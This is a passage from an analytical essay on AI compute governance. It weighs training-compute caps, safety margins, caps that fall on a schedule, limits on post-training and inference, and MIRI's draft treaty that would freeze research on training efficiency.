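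Writing a law in effective compute is much harder. Suppose a treaty capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP "at 2026 efficiency". In 2029 an inspector would have to divide that figure by three years of software progress. If efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year, the limit would be 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If it improved sixty-fold a year, the limit would be 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than 50,000 times lower. Both rates come from published estimates.

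A single conversion factor also assumes that progress helps small and large runs equally. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* couldn't test this because it had too few starting models at different scales. And only the developer knows how efficient its unpublished methods are, so it could understate that efficiency to be allowed a larger run. Inspectors can check raw FLOP from the chips used and the hours they ran, which is the main reason to regulate FLOP. Effective compute therefore works well for forecasts but poorly for a limit that rivals have to verify.

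### Margins for what comes later

Developers' own safety policies leave a margin for future enhancements. Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and would set its warning tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute of the dangerous level. A year later, reasoning training alone gave a gain of about tenfold, which was more than the whole margin.

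Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They think thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. However, no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't judge whether a margin is large enough.

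The safety margin for enhancements should be calculated together with the compute cap. In the invented example, the cap for a 1% risk was 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before enhancements. Suppose a cautious regulator then subtracts a worst-case gain of 2.16 orders of magnitude (OOM), which the true gain has only a 1% chance of exceeding. The cap falls to about 10²² FLOP. But this assumes both that danger begins at unusually low training compute and that the gain is unusually large, so the real risk at that cap is about 0.1%. Combining the two uncertainties properly gives a cap of 8 × 10²² FLOP for a 1% risk, about eight times higher.

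A safety margin works better against one-time surprises, such as a scaffold nobody has thought of yet, than against steady progress, which eventually uses up a margin of any size.

### Lowering the cap on a schedule

A cap that falls every year is the obvious way to account for steady progress. Existing law has no such mechanism. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the act contains no formula for doing so, and cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. Raising it makes sense for a rule meant to pick out the few most advanced models, because training runs keep growing. A cap meant to prevent a dangerous capability has to fall, because progress reduces the training compute needed to reach that capability.

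The rate is hard to choose. The table shows the risk after three years for a cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, where the invented distribution gives an initial risk of 9%.

| True yearly fall in compute needed | Cap falls threefold a year (to 3.7 × 10²²) | Cap falls tenfold a year (to 10²¹) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 3-fold | 9% | 0.3% |
| 10-fold | 52% | 9% |
| 60-fold | 98% | 77% |

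If the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous falls tenfold a year, lowering the cap threefold a year lets the risk rise from 9% to 52% in three years, compared with 91% under a fixed cap. Lowering the cap too fast gives up useful models for very little added safety.

Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, but they calculate that this limit, too, would have to shrink as fast as algorithms improve to keep giving the same assurance. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the limit would fall below one chip in about two and a half years. They expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult.

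The procedure Scher and colleagues propose would let the head of the treaty's technical body lower a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it. Either country could therefore restore the old threshold by doing nothing. An automatic schedule would keep lowering the threshold unless both countries agreed to stop it, which seems safer if negotiators can agree on a rate at the start.

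A schedule still applies only to new training. It does nothing about a model someone trained under an earlier, higher cap.

### Limits on post-training and inference

Scher and colleagues would also ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. That limit would have stopped some important work, including the fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, which used about 3.5 times as much compute. DeepSeek-R1's post-training probably used about eight times the limit, assuming it took 20% of a total of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit would have less effect on new models trained under a 10²⁴ FLOP cap. On Ord's exchange rate, the best split of that cap between pre-training and reinforcement learning puts 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP into reinforcement learning, but holding it to 10²³ would lower the model's effective compute by only about 12%.

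The post-training limit is harder to enforce than the main cap. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so an undeclared reinforcement learning run might take between six months and two years. The proposed limit also applies to each run separately, so negotiators would have to decide whether to add up successive runs on the same model. If they didn't, a developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP over ten runs.

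In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping both an AI system's total training compute and the operations per second it may use for inference. A speed limit could prevent a company from running a model as thousands of fast copies working on one project, but it would do little to stop someone who wants only a few answers. In the earlier example, one task at 10,000 times the usual compute took a single H100 about five hours. A speed limit strict enough to prevent that would also prevent almost all ordinary use.

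A limit on compute per task would constrain one long chain of reasoning, but a user who wants 10,000 independent attempts can send them as 10,000 separate tasks.

Limits on inference work best on customers of cooperative companies. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a state running models on its own chips. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model.

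Scher and colleagues chose not to cap inference on existing models. They judged in 2025 that these models weren't capable enough to need it, and continued use gives countries a reason to join the agreement. Inspectors can also tell training from inference fairly easily, but it is far harder to tell dangerous inference from harmless inference. Training is easy to distinguish because it requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does.

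If someone trained a dangerous model, Barnett would have inspectors either detect forbidden uses or ensure that chips run only approved models. He hopes that dangerous amounts of inference might need clusters large enough to be monitored already. That looks doubtful for a single task, because by the earlier estimate sixteen H100s could do a billion-token run, roughly a week of skilled work, in a little over a day. Their combined 1,280 GB of memory could hold an open model of about one terabyte.

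### A treaty that freezes research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) combines most of these fixes. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring above 10²², and freeze research that makes AI training more efficient.

MIRI set the ban below the training compute of existing models. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would both have exceeded the limit. MIRI reasons that nobody knows how far beyond today's frontier superintelligence lies, so the cautious choice is to stay behind the frontier. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight. The lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident.

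The cap would weaken somewhat before it took effect. MIRI expected that governments would not be able to adopt such an agreement for one or two years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match what 4 × 10²⁴ achieved about 15 months earlier. If it falls tenfold a year, the gap would be about seven months.

Once the treaty took effect, the freeze would rely mainly on inspection. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would hand over its code and data, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. They would allow only techniques on an approved list. Governments would also ban research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training spread across small clusters, and on more efficient AI chips. To check compliance, they would interview and keep track of the people able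 to do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them.

A freeze that stopped progress on algorithms and data would also improve the danger estimate. MIRI suggests that forecasters might then make solid predictions from scaling laws.

But the danger-onset distribution would probably still shift somewhat. The approved list would include methods that developers already knew but hadn't yet combined or used well, so some progress could continue without new research. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval, and anyone with a secret method could use it there. A single discovery can greatly reduce the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual rate. Barnett adds that interviewing human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems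 could do the research.

Even small amounts of progress during the freeze would add up, because Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. If the freeze slowed progress to 1.2-fold a year, the compute needed would fall by 0.8 OOM in ten years, and the risk at 10²⁴ FLOP in the invented example would rise from 9% to 26%. Without a freeze, threefold progress a year would cut the compute needed by almost 5 OOM over the same period. The freeze would therefore do more than any other part of the treaty to keep the estimate valid, but governments would still have to lower the cap from time to time.

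The freeze is weakest on scaffolds. MIRI's commentary on the draft mentions research into better inference methods, but the draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models covers only those that change a model's weights, which excludes prompting. Writing a better scaffold requires no training run that inspectors could notice, and millions of people can try it. The treaty would also encourage research on specific applications such as drug discovery, and some of the resulting tools and data could help with dangerous biology.

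A growing stock of chips can weaken a pause even if algorithms and capabilities don't improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. In the model, installed compute keeps doubling every six months, so a rival that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Voluntary cooperation would stop being worthwhile for both sides after 18.9 months, when 6.9 months would be left to respond. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that point to 31.8 months. The inputs are illustrative, and the stock of chips would grow more slowly if governments used the draft treaty's power to limit production, but the model is still a good argument for using that power early.

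Existing models are a more serious problem. The treaty would let people keep using them whatever their training compute, and post-train them with up to 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the cap. A new model trained at the cap would need a 500-fold gain to match it, while anyone who has Grok 4 could begin post-training from its current level.

The treaty's safety depends on how much enhancements can add to the best models trained before it, and on whether AI can become dangerous with less than 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. MIRI assumed that the models of 2025 weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but thought they might be close to some dangerous capabilities, since developers could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Governments can't recall weights that people have already downloaded,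 and each year without a treaty lets people download stronger models.

### Rules for systems, companies and cloud providers

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, rejects training thresholds more broadly. According to *Beyond Training*, she argues that these thresholds ignore improvements at inference and rely on a link between training compute and risk that is unstable and does not rise steadily. GPT-5 supports her second point, since it outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. A threshold set between the two would have caught only GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

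Goemans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose keeping rules based on a model's capabilities and adding others. Companies that build powerful products, such as coding agents, on someone else's model would test those products themselves. Developers would watch public leaderboards and forums for new enhancements and reassess models they had already released. Cloud providers could verify their customers' identities and look for unusual amounts of inference. These rules would cover scaffolds and inference budgets, which a cap on training compute can't.

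All of these rules also depend on there being a company to regulate. Goemans and colleagues concede that rules for organisations work poorly for open models, and that a cloud provider may not be able to tell a search for software flaws from ordinary heavy use. A person with downloaded weights and a few chips falls outside them entirely. A cap on training compute, by contrast, can prevent that person from having a sufficiently capable model to download.

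Defenders of caps argue that training compute still limits what enhancements can achieve. The plateaus in longer reasoning and the chess experiments give this argument some support. If algorithms stay fixed, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP probably can't reach every capability of one trained with 10²⁷, whatever enhancements its users add.

This is a good argument for having a cap, but it doesn't show where to set it, because researchers have seen the limit mostly on ordinary tests and with modest numbers of attempts. By the 2023 estimates, a million attempts at a problem with an easily checked answer could substitute for a 1,000-fold increase in training compute, enough to close the gap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. In biology, where answers are much harder to check, the same cap probably leaves a much larger margin.
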